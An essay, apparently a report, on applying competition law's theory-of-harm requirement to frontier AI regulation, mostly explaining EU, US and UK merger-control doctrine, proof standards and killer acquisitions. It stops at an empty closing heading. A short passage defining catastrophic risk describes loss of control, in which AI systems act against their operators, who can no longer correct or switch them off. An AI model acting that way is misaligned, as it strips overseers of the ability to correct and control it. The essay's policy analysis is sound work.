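# Applying antitrust's theory-of-harm requirement to the regulation of frontier AI risks

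## What a theory of harm is and why it might matter for AI

When an AI developer wants to release a powerful new model, a regulator may have to decide whether to allow it before the model has hurt anyone. Competition authorities routinely make decisions of this kind when they review mergers, usually before the companies combine and so before the deal has raised prices for any customer. To stop a merger, an authority has to set out a theory of harm, which is a causal account of how the deal would damage an interest the law protects, specific enough for others to test against evidence. Whether AI regulators should have to do the same before they restrict a model is an open question.

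A harmful merger that regulators fail to block may leave customers overpaying for years, while people who worry about advanced AI fear mass deaths or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. No one appears to have published a full proposal to apply the theory-of-harm requirement to the most capable AI models, so anyone judging the idea has to piece it together from what lawyers and economists have written about competition and what others have written about AI.

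Siciliani, Riefa and Gamper (2019), in *Consumer Theories of Harm*, trace the requirement to the years around 2000, when an EU court annulled several decisions of the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. Until then, the Commission had condemned some practices for their form, whatever their effects. Under Mario Monti, then the competition commissioner, it began to base its cases on likely effects and to ask whether companies would have an incentive to harm competition as well as the ability. Price-fixing cartels remained illegal whatever their effects in a particular case, because theory and experience leave little doubt that they do damage. An AI rule that applied to every model above a certain size would also be based on form, because it would apply whatever a particular model's likely effects.

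An authority need not wait until someone has been harmed. Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, writes that public enforcers in most cases need to show only an "unreasonable danger" that harm will occur. But the account of harm must fit the particular case. In *Theories of harm in competition law cases*, Digital Freedom Fund advises people considering a case that potential harm may suffice, depending on the legal test, but that "harm to competition in general" does not.

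### The parts of a theory of harm

If the owners of a town's two petrol stations want to merge, a theory of harm against the deal has four parts. The *protected interest* is what the law is meant to protect, here the price and quality that drivers get. The *causal mechanism* is the chain of steps from the deal to the damage. Today a driver who dislikes one station's price can go to the other, which keeps both prices down. After the merger, the same owner gets the money either way and has less reason to keep prices low. The *counterfactual* is what would happen without the deal. If the second station was about to close anyway, the merger may change very little, and an authority that compared the merged firm with two healthy rivals would blame the deal for a loss that would have happened without it. The *evidence* is the facts showing that the theory applies to this town. Sales records, for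 example, might show how many drivers switch when one station raises its price by a few cents.

*In Search of the Theory of Harm in EU Consumer Law* (Esposito and Sibony, 2019) divides the idea a little differently, into three layers: a general doctrine of what counts as harm, a stock of accepted explanations of how harm comes about, and a scenario for the case at hand. One accepted explanation is the margin squeeze. A company owns a network that its rivals depend on, and it charges them so much for access, and its own customers so little, that the rivals cannot make money. When the Commission brought such a case against Deutsche Telekom, it needed facts about that company's charges as well as the general explanation.

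Different institutions are responsible for these layers. Courts decide what counts as harm, because that is a question of law. The authority has wide discretion over which explanation to pursue, and courts then check whether it is coherent and whether any facts contradict it. The available explanations don't come from economics alone. American and European authorities differ over whether to act against excessive prices, and Esposito and Sibony report that the Israeli competition authority attributed this entirely to a disagreement about whether competition or enforcement controls prices better.

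AI researchers have their own terms for two of the four parts. A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to a given harm, so it describes the causal mechanism. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and other models already make possible, so measuring it requires a counterfactual. If a library book explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium just as well as a new model does, the model's explanation adds little marginal risk.

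### Proof and error

*Merger control* is the review of company mergers by a public authority, usually before they take effect. In the EU, the Commission reviews the largest deals. It has approved over 99% of past mergers, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). In December 2026, the Commission adopted new guidelines for mergers notified from the start of 2027. It had organised the April 2026 draft around theories of harm instead of types of merger, according to Slaughter and May's *New EC merger guidelines*, so the concept is now central to how EU officials present their work.

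Two rules decide who wins when the facts are unclear. The *burden of proof* determines which side must prove a point and loses if it does not. The *standard of proof* is how convinced the decision-maker must be. Suppose a landlord wants to keep part of a deposit because of a cracked window. If the landlord has the burden and neither side has evidence, the tenant gets the money back. If the standard is "more likely than not", the landlord can win with evidence only slightly better than the tenant's, but the same evidence would fail under the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt". The draft EU guidelines split the burden, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU merger guidelines formalising a decade of enforcement practice*. The Commission had to demonstrate harm, and the merging companies had to substantiate the benefits they claimed with their own "theory of benefit". The law firm Quinn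 Emanuel noted that the draft set an equivalent standard of evidence for both.

A *presumption* is a legal rule that treats proof of one fact as proof of another until someone rebuts it. For example, if a tenant's window is cracked, a signed inventory that lists it as intact on moving-in day might count as proof that the tenant cracked it, unless the tenant can produce an earlier photograph of the crack. Esposito observes in *Investigating Digital Vulnerability with Theories of Harms* that adopting theories of harm sometimes simplified the analysis for competition authorities, because it allowed courts to accept presumptions. Requiring a theory of harm can therefore reduce a regulator's work once a type of harm is familiar, even though the requirement looks like a pure burden.

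Any rule of proof produces mistakes. A *false positive* restricts something harmless, and a *false negative* allows something harmful. Making a smoke alarm less sensitive reduces false positives from burnt toast but makes it more likely to miss a fire, which is a false negative. *Error costs* are the losses from both kinds of mistake, each weighted by how often it occurs.

Competition lawyers have worried a good deal about condemning harmless conduct. Siciliani, Riefa and Gamper value a cogent theory of harm partly because it lowers that risk. They describe a manufacturer and a shop that agree to deal only with each other. The agreement may shut out rivals, but it may also be why the shop finds it worth training its staff to advise on the product. If an authority wrongly condemns one such agreement, it can deter other firms from agreements that would have helped their customers. With AI,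 many people worry more about failing to stop something harmful.

### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of mass casualties, very large economic loss or lasting loss of human control over AI, though laws set their own thresholds. These risks are usually divided into three categories. *Misuse* is when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, such as by building a biological weapon. An *accident* is when an AI system causes harm that nobody intended, for example by failing in a way its operators did not foresee while helping to run a power grid. *Loss of control* is when AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people can no longer correct the systems or switch them off.

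A theory of harm would look different for misuse, accidents and loss of control. Merger lawyers' questions about ability and incentive carry over fairly well to misuse, where a regulator would ask who could cause the harm with the model's help and whether they would want to. Nobody intends an accident, so there a regulator would look at where companies have installed the system and what depends on it. A theory of harm for loss of control has to cover how the AI system itself would behave in circumstances that may never have arisen before, so records of past cases help much less.

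AI lawmaking is generally imprecise about harm. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count over 1,200 AI bills that American state lawmakers introduced in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The bills covered subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI, but journalists called them all "AI legislation". Curl and Rozenshtein argue that interventions are likely to work better the more precisely policymakers can identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. That is a good reason to state the harm clearly when writing a law, but a much weaker reason to make a regulator prove the harm for each model before acting.

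### An earlier attempt in consumer law

Lawyers have already tried to apply competition law's idea of a theory of harm to consumer law, which covers misleading advertising, unfair contract terms and faulty goods. In 2016 and 2017 the European Commission ran a "fitness check" of EU consumer law to see whether the existing directives still served their purpose. Esposito and Sibony searched the documents, over 4,000 pages, for an account of the harms the law is meant to prevent, which such a review could be expected to include.

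They found that the Commission's reasoning was circular. It mostly treated consumers as harmed when a trader broke the existing rules, so anything the rules allowed did not count as harm. The implied counterfactual was a world in which every trader obeyed the directives, so the only failure the Commission could identify was weak enforcement.

One study that the Commission often cited did better. It separated financial loss, lost time, psychological detriment and damage to health, and estimated that consumers in six markets lost between €20.3 billion and €58.4 billion in 2015, after compensation and without assigning a monetary value to psychological detriment. It also offered two benchmarks besides compliance with the law. One was a market with no market or regulatory failures, which Esposito and Sibony thought very complex to put into practice. The other was what consumers can reasonably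 expect, which requires first working out what they are entitled to expect.

An AI regulator could reason in the same circular way. If it defines a dangerous release as one that breaks the rules on testing and paperwork, it can measure compliance for years without learning whether the rules prevent any disaster.

Siciliani, Riefa and Gamper tried to supply what consumer law lacked. They measure harm as lost consumer surplus, roughly the amount by which a purchase is worth more to buyers than they pay for it, and they give extra weight to the losses of vulnerable people. They then describe four typical ways for a market to go wrong, which Esposito and Sibony summarise:

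- In a *scam*, such as a pyramid scheme, only naive buyers and unfair sellers are left in the market.
- In a *lemon* market, such as one for used cars, buyers cannot tell good offers from bad, and the honest sellers gradually leave.
- In a *shock*, unfair sellers have taken over, often through small print, but alert buyers still give the naive ones some protection.
- In a *subsidy*, alert buyers escape the trap and may even gain from what naive buyers overpay.

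Esposito and Sibony applied the scheme to a 2017 political dispute in which eastern European leaders complained that familiar brands were selling their countries inferior food in identical packaging, such as fish fingers with less fish. They classified the practice as part scam and part subsidy. They accepted this imperfect fit because the scheme helped them identify what was wrong with the practice more analytically and less emotionally than the politicians had.

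These proposals had practical aims. Siciliani, Riefa and Gamper believed that their model would help enforcers build more convincing cases, and that many recent disappointments might have gone differently with it. They also wanted to address harms that the law does not cover. In their second chapter, *The Limitations of Consumer Law in Tackling Consumer Harm*, they argue that the case for intervening should rest on the economic harm consumers suffer, not only on whether the law condemns the conduct. Under British law, for example, a customer who receives poor service usually has no claim unless they can show that the business departed from standard practice. Esposito and Sibony hoped to give legislators better guidance when they revise the law, and to help sort online practices between consumer law, data protection and competition law. They added that authorities cannot measure a harm they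 have not defined. They also expected companies to fight more decisions in court, because maximum fines were about to rise to 4% of worldwide turnover.

Siciliani, Riefa and Gamper themselves say that in competition law, theories of harm narrowed what counted as an infringement and put the onus on the authorities. Consumer lawyers, by contrast, wanted to use them to find more harms to act on. A theory of harm can therefore expand or restrict what a regulator can do, depending on whether lawmakers use it to look for harms or require it before the regulator can act.

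Esposito and Sibony also warned against overlooking the differences between competition law and consumer law. The two have different aims, so they may need different theories of harm. Competition law consists mainly of a few broad rules that the Commission enforces directly, and EU judges who review its decisions have had to engage with economic argument. Consumer law grew out of national private law, where economics never had much influence. It is spread over many directives that national authorities enforce, and the EU's top court mostly interprets the texts without deciding the cases. The same conduct may count as harmful in one country and not in another, and the harm can include distress as well as financial loss. In his later chapter, Esposito still thought the idea had yet to receive the attention it deserves.

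For theories of harm, frontier AI looks closer to consumer law than to competition law. Its harms go well beyond money, and there is no case law on AI catastrophes from which to build a set of accepted theories.

Lawmakers therefore have three options. They could require a theory of harm, so that a regulator who wants to delay or restrict a model must explain how it would lead to catastrophe and prove that account to a set standard. They could replace the requirement, perhaps with the *precautionary principle*, the view that serious threats can justify action before scientists have established the harm. Another possible replacement is a duty on the developer to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Or they could adapt the requirement, still demanding a specific, testable account but changing who has to prove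 what, and to what standard.

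## How a merger authority builds and proves its case

Merger authorities have decades of practice in meeting the theory-of-harm requirement, so their methods give a fair idea of what an AI regulator would have to do. The bicycle companies in the example below are imaginary, but the questions about them come from the European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), published for comment in April.

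### A supplier buys one of its customers

A bicycle gear maker wants to buy a bicycle maker. Other bicycle makers use the same gears, and they worry that the merged firm will stop supplying them or charge them more. Lawyers call this *foreclosure*, which means using strength in one market to hold back rivals in a related one. The Commission must show all three parts of the theory: that the merged firm would be able to do this, that it would have an incentive to, and that competition would suffer as a result.

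Ability depends mostly on the rivals' alternatives. If other manufacturers make gears that are just as good and can step up production, the rivals will buy from them. The Commission also considers whether the rivals could redesign their bicycles or help a new supplier get started. The deal itself may also free up gears for the rivals. If the bicycle maker in the deal used to buy some of its gears elsewhere and switches to its new owner's, its old supplier will have spare capacity to sell to them.

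The Commission is unlikely to rely on a rival's existing supply contract, because contracts expire and companies can renegotiate them. To protect the rival, a contract would have to cover every practical way of cutting it off. The rival would also have to be able to notice a breach, prove it in court and get a remedy in time. It would struggle to catch a supplier that delivers a little late or keeps its newest model for its own bicycles.

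The incentive depends on whether refusing to supply rivals would raise the merged firm's total profit. Suppose that the firm refuses to supply gears for 100 bicycles that its rivals would have made. It earns €10 on each set of gears, so the refusal costs it €1,000. Some of the rivals' customers then find those bicycles more expensive or out of stock, and 30 of them buy the merged firm's bicycles instead. The firm earns €40 on each of these, gears included, or €1,200 in total, so the refusal raises its profit by €200. Before the merger, the same refusal would have cost the gear maker at least €700, because it would have lost €1,000 and earned back at most €300 by selling gears for the 30 extra bicycles. The other €900 would have gone to a separate company.

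The Commission can break the 30 customers down into two rates. The *departure rate* is the share of the rivals' customers who leave them, and the *diversion ratio* is the share of those leavers who go to the merged firm. If 60 of the 100 leave and half of them choose the merged firm, the gain is:

100 × 60% × 50% × €40 = €1,200

With a diversion ratio of 40%, only 24 customers would switch. The firm would gain €960 from them but lose €40 overall by refusing. It would break even at 25 customers, so a fairly small error in either rate can change whether the refusal is profitable.

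In 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) dropped a theory of harm while reviewing Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard, which publishes the Call of Duty games. The CMA had at first thought that Microsoft would profit from keeping Call of Duty off Sony's PlayStation, because players would buy Microsoft's Xbox instead. After receiving better data on what players spend, it concluded that Microsoft would lose a lot of money that way. It kept a separate theory of harm about cloud gaming.

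Instead of refusing to supply its rivals, the merged firm could charge them more for gears. Before the merger, the gear maker had presumably set its most profitable price, so raising it by one euro would have gained about as much from the rivals who kept buying as it lost from those who stopped. After the merger, the firm also earns the profit on a bicycle when the increase leads a buyer to switch to its own brand. This adds €15 on average for each customer who leaves a rival, because half of them switch to the merged firm's brand and each brings €30 on top of the €10 for the gears. A price rise can therefore be profitable even where a refusal would not. The merged firm can also negotiate harder with rivals, because it loses less if talks fail.

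A firm may also have less incentive to cut off rivals if it fears for its reputation. The Commission gives this little weight without evidence, because a supplier can treat one or two small customers badly without many people noticing. The incentive may also be weaker if cutting off rivals is itself illegal, so the Commission quickly assesses how clearly unlawful the conduct would be, how likely anyone is to detect it and what the penalty might be.

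Even a firm that could cut off its rivals and would gain from it might do little damage. If those rivals sell 3% of all bicycles and a dozen other makers use different gears, riders will hardly notice. The Commission looks at how much of the market the affected rivals supply, how hard they compete and how much the gears matter to them. The rivals don't have to go bankrupt for there to be harm, because higher costs may weaken them as competitors. The Commission does not always have to calculate what riders would lose.

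A merger authority assesses a deal by comparing its effects with what would happen without it. The Commission normally starts from the market as it was before the merger and adjusts for future events only if it can predict them with sufficient certainty. If the companies argue that one of them was about to collapse anyway, they must prove that the firm would soon have left the market, that there was no less harmful alternative, such as another buyer, and that its factories and brands would also have left the market without the merger.

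The Commission may use any kind of evidence, and a statistical model does not automatically carry more weight than an email. Emails and board papers are especially persuasive if employees wrote them before they had a merger to defend. Documents that companies write around the time of the announcement or later do little to clear them, and a lack of incriminating documents does not prove that a merger is harmless. Treating documents this way seems sensible for any regulator if the companies it oversees know it will read their files. Rivals' complaints are also useful, although the Commission bears in mind that rivals have commercial reasons to complain.

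### How sure the Commission has to be

The standard of proof in EU merger cases comes mainly from three disputes that reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

The first was about a harm some years away. Tetra Laval, which dominated carton packaging, wanted to buy Sidel, a French company that made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the deal in 2001. It expected drinks companies to move gradually from cartons to plastic, and feared that Tetra would use its hold over carton customers to steer them to Sidel's machines. For that to damage competition, customers would have to switch materials, Tetra would have to put pressure on them, the pressure would have to work, and Sidel's rivals would have to be weakened as a result. A lower EU court annulled the decision, and in 2005 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment. It described the chains of cause and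 effect in such cases as "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish", and said this made the quality of the Commission's evidence particularly important.

The European Commission's draft applies the same standard of proof to every merger, although *Tetra Laval* could be read as setting a higher one for complicated theories. A complicated case may still take better evidence to meet that standard, because each uncertain step makes the whole theory less likely. If a theory has three steps and each is 70% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole theory is only about 34% likely (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). For the whole theory to be more likely than not, each step has to be about 80% likely, or about 89% if there are six steps. Courts do not do this calculation, but the same problem affects any long causal story, including threat models for AI.

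In *Impala* (2008), the Court of Justice held that the Commission must meet the same standard of proof to approve a merger as to block one. The Commission had allowed Sony and Bertelsmann to combine their recorded-music businesses, and Impala, an association of independent record companies, challenged the approval. EU law contains no presumption that a merger is harmful or that it is harmless, and the Commission has to decide according to the outcome that is "most likely to ensue".

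This did not settle how likely the harm had to be. In 2016, the Commission stopped the owner of the mobile network Three from buying O2, which would have left Britain with three mobile networks instead of four. In 2020, the lower court annulled that decision too, saying that the Commission had to show a "strong probability" of harm. In 2023, the Court of Justice held in *CK Telecoms*, named after the company that wanted to buy O2, that the Commission only has to show that harm is more likely than not. It sent the case back to the lower court.

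The "more likely than not" standard gives equal weight to mistaken prohibitions and mistaken approvals, which is easier to accept for phone tariffs than for rare disasters. The standard applies to the overall conclusion, not to each fact behind it, so, as Mondaq points out, the Commission can rely on the evidence as a whole. That helps when several weak pieces of evidence support the same step in a theory, but much less when the theory requires many uncertain steps to all happen.

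EU courts leave the Commission some discretion over economic predictions, including how much weight to give rival economic studies. But they check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it can support the conclusion.

### The American shortcut

In the United States, by contrast, Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which Congress passed in 1914, forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". In 1962, the Supreme Court explained that "may be" showed a concern with "probabilities, not certainties". The government must therefore prove, on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, that a merger creates a reasonable probability of harm. That standard applies to whether the probability exists, rather than to whether the harm will occur. Courts have not put a number on how probable the harm must be.

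A year later, in *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court made it even easier for the government to prove its case. Philadelphia National Bank, the city's second-largest commercial bank, wanted to merge with the third-largest, Girard Trust. Together they would have held at least 30% of the local market. The Court wanted a test simple enough for courts and businesses to use. It ruled that a merger that gives one firm an undue share of the market and makes the market significantly more concentrated is so likely to harm competition that judges must stop it unless clear evidence shows otherwise. The government could now start with market shares and did not have to trace every step from the merger to higher prices.

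The agencies usually measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding up the results. Five firms with 20% each give 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them merge, the total becomes 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. In their 2023 guidelines, the American agencies presumed harm if a merger raised the total by more than 100 and left it above 1,800, so this merger, which adds 800, would qualify.

The presumption is only as good as the link between market share and harm, so companies have to be able to rebut it. In *Baker Hughes* (1990), a federal appeals court in Washington set out the steps that courts still follow:

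1. The government shows that the merger would lead to undue concentration, which creates a presumption of harm.
2. The companies produce evidence that the market shares give a misleading picture. The stronger the government's initial case, the more they need.
3. If they succeed, the government has to come back with further evidence of harm. It bears the burden of persuading the court from start to finish.

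The government lost that case, which concerned a merger between makers of underground drilling rigs. The companies sold so few rigs that market shares varied widely from year to year, and the buyers were sophisticated enough to protect their own interests. The court also refused to require the companies to show "clearly" that the merger was harmless. The presumption survived, but it now mainly determines which side must produce evidence next.

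The two US federal antitrust agencies challenge very few mergers. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and Mergers*, estimates that there are 15,000 to 25,000 American mergers a year, of which roughly 10–15% are large enough that the companies must report them. In 2024, the agencies challenged 32, or one or two in every thousand of all mergers, and this small caseload is part of the reason they can build elaborate cases.

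### Two thresholds in Britain

British law sets a low bar for investigating a merger and a higher one for prohibiting it. In the first phase, the CMA asks whether it "is or may be the case" that the merger could be expected to lessen competition substantially. Lawyers usually call this a realistic prospect of harm, and the probability can be well below 50%. In the second phase, the CMA has to decide whether such harm is more likely than not. If it gave the bicycle merger a 30% chance of harming competition, it should investigate in depth, but it would have to let the merger through if its estimate was still 30% after months of work.

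There are two thresholds because a mistaken prohibition harms the companies much more than an unnecessary investigation does. An unnecessary investigation takes some months and costs a lot in legal fees, while a mistaken prohibition stops the whole deal. The EU has a similar system, in which the Commission opens an in-depth investigation if it has "serious doubts" about a merger.

### Waiting, deadlines and documents

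These standards would be of little use if companies could merge while the authority was still deciding. Once they have closed factories, moved staff and shared secrets, they are hard to separate into independent competitors again. In the EU, companies may not complete a large merger until the Commission has approved it, or they risk a fine of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. In 2018, the Commission fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million for taking control of PT Portugal too early, though the courts later reduced the fine slightly. In Britain, companies do not have to notify the CMA of a merger or wait for its approval, but the CMA can order them to keep their businesses separate while it investigates.

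The authority also has to meet deadlines. The Commission has 25 working days for a first review and another 90 for an in-depth investigation, with limited extensions. If it misses a deadline, EU law treats the merger as approved. The whole process takes longer in practice, because companies often talk to officials for months before filing the notification that starts the review period. The Commission can also suspend the deadline if companies are late with information it has ordered them to provide. In the United States, companies normally have to wait 30 days after filing before completing the merger. If the agency then demands more documents, they usually have to wait until 30 days after supplying them.

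An authority that relies on companies for its facts needs a way to punish them for misleading it. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. In 2017 the Commission found that Facebook staff had known in 2014 that such matching was possible, and fined the company €110 million. It left the merger approval in place because it had not relied on that claim alone.

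Authorities also have options between approval and prohibition. If the European Commission finds a problem, the companies may offer to change the deal. The Commission may prohibit the merger if they do not propose an adequate solution (European Commission, 2026). The gear maker could sell one of its factories to a competitor or promise to supply rival bicycle makers on fair terms. A sale is usually easier to enforce, because someone has to keep checking that a promise is being kept. In the Activision case, the Commission accepted ten-year licences that let other companies stream the games. The CMA first blocked the deal, then cleared a new version in which Microsoft gave up many of the streaming rights to another publisher, Ubisoft.

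Finally, the authority has to answer to a court. American agencies need a judge's order to stop companies that are determined to merge. The Commission can prohibit a merger itself, but the companies can then ask the EU courts to annul the decision, and rivals can challenge an approval, as Impala did. These challenges take time. In the Three and O2 case, seven years passed between the Commission's decision and the Court of Justice's ruling on the standard of proof, and by then O2 had merged with Virgin Media.

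### The companies' theory of benefit

The April draft asks the companies for a theory of benefit, which has to explain how the merger would lead to benefits such as lower prices or better products. For example, the bicycle maker used to pay €10 more for each set of gears than the set cost to produce. After the merger it gets its gears at cost, so it might sell its bicycles for less.

The companies would have to support this with evidence the Commission can verify. They would also have to show that riders would share in the saving and that the companies could not get it without merging, perhaps through a better supply contract. The more serious and certain the harm, the more certain the benefits have to be. If the merger would create a near-monopoly, the Commission thinks it highly unlikely that any benefits would be enough.

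The European Commission puts this burden on the companies partly because they usually have the relevant facts. An AI developer likewise knows far more than a regulator about how it trained and tested its model.

In practice, companies have rarely relied on such benefits because the standard of proof was so high, according to Slaughter and May. The economic consultancy Analysis Group (2026) reports that the European Commission has never formally cleared a merger because of its benefits alone. The Commission described a joint venture between Airbus and Air France to maintain parts for A350 aircraft as the first example of a renewed role for such benefits. Officials found some of the claimed savings plausible at first sight but could not verify them in the first phase of the review. They still approved the venture without conditions, so the savings are unlikely to have decided the outcome.

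The Commission adopted the final guidelines on 7 December. Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026) presented them as a relaxation, while The Brussels Times expected stricter scrutiny. Both views have some support. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) lists advice on when greater size can be good for competition, and new guidance on large companies that buy young firms to shut down their products. The final version also covers benefits in detail, including innovations that take years to appear.

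The new guidelines leave the standard of proof where *CK Telecoms* put it, because the Commission cannot overrule the Court of Justice. White & Case's *The European Commission’s new draft Merger Guidelines* (2026) similarly notes that guidelines cannot alter the basic legal test, which is in the Merger Regulation. The Commission has more freedom over how companies should present the benefits of their mergers. In September, the EU's top competition official still planned to clarify the draft, including how environmental resilience could help a merger win approval, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*.

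### How much causation an authority has to prove

Measuring competition across a whole market is very hard. Nachbar, a law professor at the University of Virginia, points out in *Causation and Power in Antitrust Enforcement* (2026) that authorities only have to work out how particular conduct changes it. Sometimes this is easy, just as no one needs a precise instrument to know that a hole in the bottom of a rain barrel will let water out. But authorities still have to connect the conduct with the change in competition, which Nachbar calls antitrust's "causation problem".

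Merger authorities avoid much of this problem by proving something easier. In the bicycle case, the Commission would show that the merged firm could cut off its rivals and would profit from it, and then infer that it probably would do so. In *Philadelphia National Bank*, the Supreme Court allowed judges to infer harm from market shares. The draft guidelines are explicit about this for mergers that might help the remaining companies in a market coordinate their prices. The Commission asks whether such a merger would make conditions more favourable to coordination, and does not try to predict whether the companies will coordinate.

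These inferences are reasonable because economists have seen many companies respond to profit in predictable ways. An AI regulator could use the same method to predict how people might misuse a model, since their motives are familiar enough. It would have much less evidence to draw on if the danger came from the model's own behaviour.

According to Hovenkamp, how much causation a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is and what remedy it seeks. A public agency exists partly to manage future risks, so it can usually act before anyone is harmed. To get damages, a private company must prove that the illegal conduct injured it, and to get a court order, it must show that the conduct threatens it in particular. If the gear maker illegally cut off a rival, the rival could claim damages only by showing that it lost money as a result.

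Hovenkamp finds the same division elsewhere in the law, particularly between criminal law and private claims for injury. The police can arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone, but a pedestrian can claim compensation only after an accident. On this view, a regulator that wants to delay an AI model should not need the kind of proof a victim would need to sue the developer after being harmed.

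## How merger control treats distant and speculative harms

Suppose the bicycle gear maker buys a start-up with a prototype electronic gear and no customers. The deal harms cyclists only if the prototype would have worked, the start-up would have found the money to manufacture it, and enough people would have wanted it. The authority cannot measure a departure rate or diversion ratio, because nobody has bought the product yet.

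Purchases of young firms are the hardest cases in merger control because the harm is the loss of a rival or an invention that might never have appeared. Suppose one in ten start-ups bought by large companies would otherwise have become a serious competitor. An authority that can't tell which ones, and must show in each case that harm is more likely than not, will approve every deal, including the one in ten that deprives customers of a serious competitor.

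### Killer acquisitions

A *killer acquisition* is a purchase made to shut down the target's innovation before it becomes a competing product. Smith School of Business' *Killer acquisitions we come to bury not boost innovation* gives the example of Questcor, which sold the expensive drug Acthar. A competitor began developing a synthetic version for the American market, so Questcor bought the rights to it and stopped the work. The price of Acthar kept rising sharply. In 2017 Mallinckrodt, which had since bought Questcor, paid $100 million to settle a case over the purchase with several states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies.

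Such deals are hard to spot because companies abandon most experimental drugs anyway. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for them by comparing purchased drug projects that overlapped with the buyer's existing products with purchased projects that did not. An early version of their study covered more than 35,000 American drug projects over 21 years. Buyers were less likely to develop the overlapping drugs, especially when they had the most profit to protect because they faced weak competition or their own patents still had a long time to run. Overlap should have made little difference if buyers dropped drugs only because the science was disappointing.

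Cunningham and colleagues conservatively estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. A hypothetical example shows how the gap in development can yield such an estimate. Suppose buyers continue developing 20 of every 100 acquired drugs that don't overlap with their own, but only 15 of every 100 that do. If the two groups were equally promising, 25 of the 100 overlapping drugs must have been bought to be killed, because buyers would continue 20% of the other 75, which is 15. If a fifth of all acquisitions involve overlapping drugs, killer acquisitions make up 5% of the total.

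The suspicious deals also clustered just below the size at which companies must report a merger, which suggests that some buyers were avoiding review.

This is good evidence that killer acquisitions happen, but it is much less useful against a particular buyer. In the invented example, buyers abandon 85 of the 100 overlapping drugs, 25 to protect their own sales and 60 for ordinary reasons, but an authority can't tell from the totals why any particular drug was abandoned. To review one deal, it would need more specific evidence, such as an email explaining why the buyer wanted the drug.

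In digital markets, large companies seem to shut down the start-ups they buy less often. Viktoria Robertson, a competition law professor in Vienna, notes that they often build the start-up's technology into their own services. In *Digital Merger Control* (2023), she gives three possible reasons why authorities have challenged so few of these deals: the deals do no harm, the authorities have no power to review them, or the available theories of harm don't capture what is wrong with them.

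Competition authorities often don't assess a merger because they lack the power to review it. The OECD background note *Theories of harm for digital mergers* (2023) cites an estimate that Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft made 825 acquisitions between 1987 and 2020. About 97% of their deals were not assessed by any authority. Many countries review a merger only if the companies' sales are large enough, and a promising start-up may have almost no sales. In 2017, Germany and Austria therefore added thresholds based on the purchase price, of €400 million and €200 million respectively. The European Commission tried to reach more small deals by accepting referrals from national authorities, but in 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that those authorities could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves.

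### Predicting what a company would have become

In 2013 Google bought Waze, a navigation app that collected traffic information from its users' phones. More drivers improved the information, which attracted more drivers, so a small app like Waze could grow quickly or stay small. The theory of harm was that Google had removed a future rival to Google Maps. The Office of Fair Trading, which then carried out first-phase merger reviews in Britain, did not find enough evidence that Waze would have become a much stronger competitor there. It cleared the deal without an in-depth investigation, although it needed only a realistic prospect of harm to ask for one.

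The economic consultancy Lear reviewed this and other digital merger decisions for the CMA in 2019. It thought the British authorities had been too cautious about acting on uncertain theories, and that the Waze decision may have been a missed opportunity for a challenger to Google to emerge. But Lear also accepted that the merger may have brought benefits, since Google could add Waze's traffic reports to its own maps. Six years after the merger, it was still unclear what Waze would have become on its own.

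The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had a similar problem in 2022 when it reviewed the purchase of Kustomer by Meta, formerly Facebook. Kustomer's software helps businesses answer their customers, including through Meta's messaging apps. The authority suspected that this small company and its data could later become important to Meta's wider strategy, but it could not show this with sufficient probability and dropped this theory of harm. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said it had cleared the deal "with unease".

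The European Commission, which reviewed the same purchase on behalf of several other countries, had the more immediate concern that Meta could make it harder for Kustomer's competitors to connect their software to Meta's messaging apps. The Commission approved the deal after Meta promised to keep access open for ten years. Meta spun Kustomer off in 2023, so the German authority's fears did not come true. Those fears may still have been reasonable in 2022, but the outcome makes the decision to drop the theory look better.

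In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to stop Meta from buying Within, which made Supernatural, a fitness app for virtual-reality headsets. The FTC had to predict what Meta would do without the deal, and argued that it would build its own fitness app and compete with Within for users. Such theories had long existed in American law, but according to the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Theories of Harm for Digital Mergers* (2024), no one had used them in recent history. The FTC's theory resembles what economists call a *reverse killer acquisition*, in which the buyer gives up its own project instead of the target's.

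In January 2023, Judge Edward Davila refused to halt Meta's purchase of Within, which made a virtual reality fitness app. The FTC had argued that the deal would harm competition because Meta would otherwise have entered the market itself. Davila accepted this theory in principle, but he required the probability of Meta's entry to be noticeably above 50%. Meta had plenty of money and engineers, and its staff had discussed turning Beat Saber, a popular game it owned, into a fitness product with the exercise company Peloton. But Davila found that the Beat Saber idea had not got far and that Meta lacked what it needed to make workout videos. The FTC soon dropped the case.

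Davila objected to the evidence for a single link in the chain. If Meta had approved a budget for its own app before it thought of buying Within, the same theory might well have succeeded.

### When part of the harm is already visible

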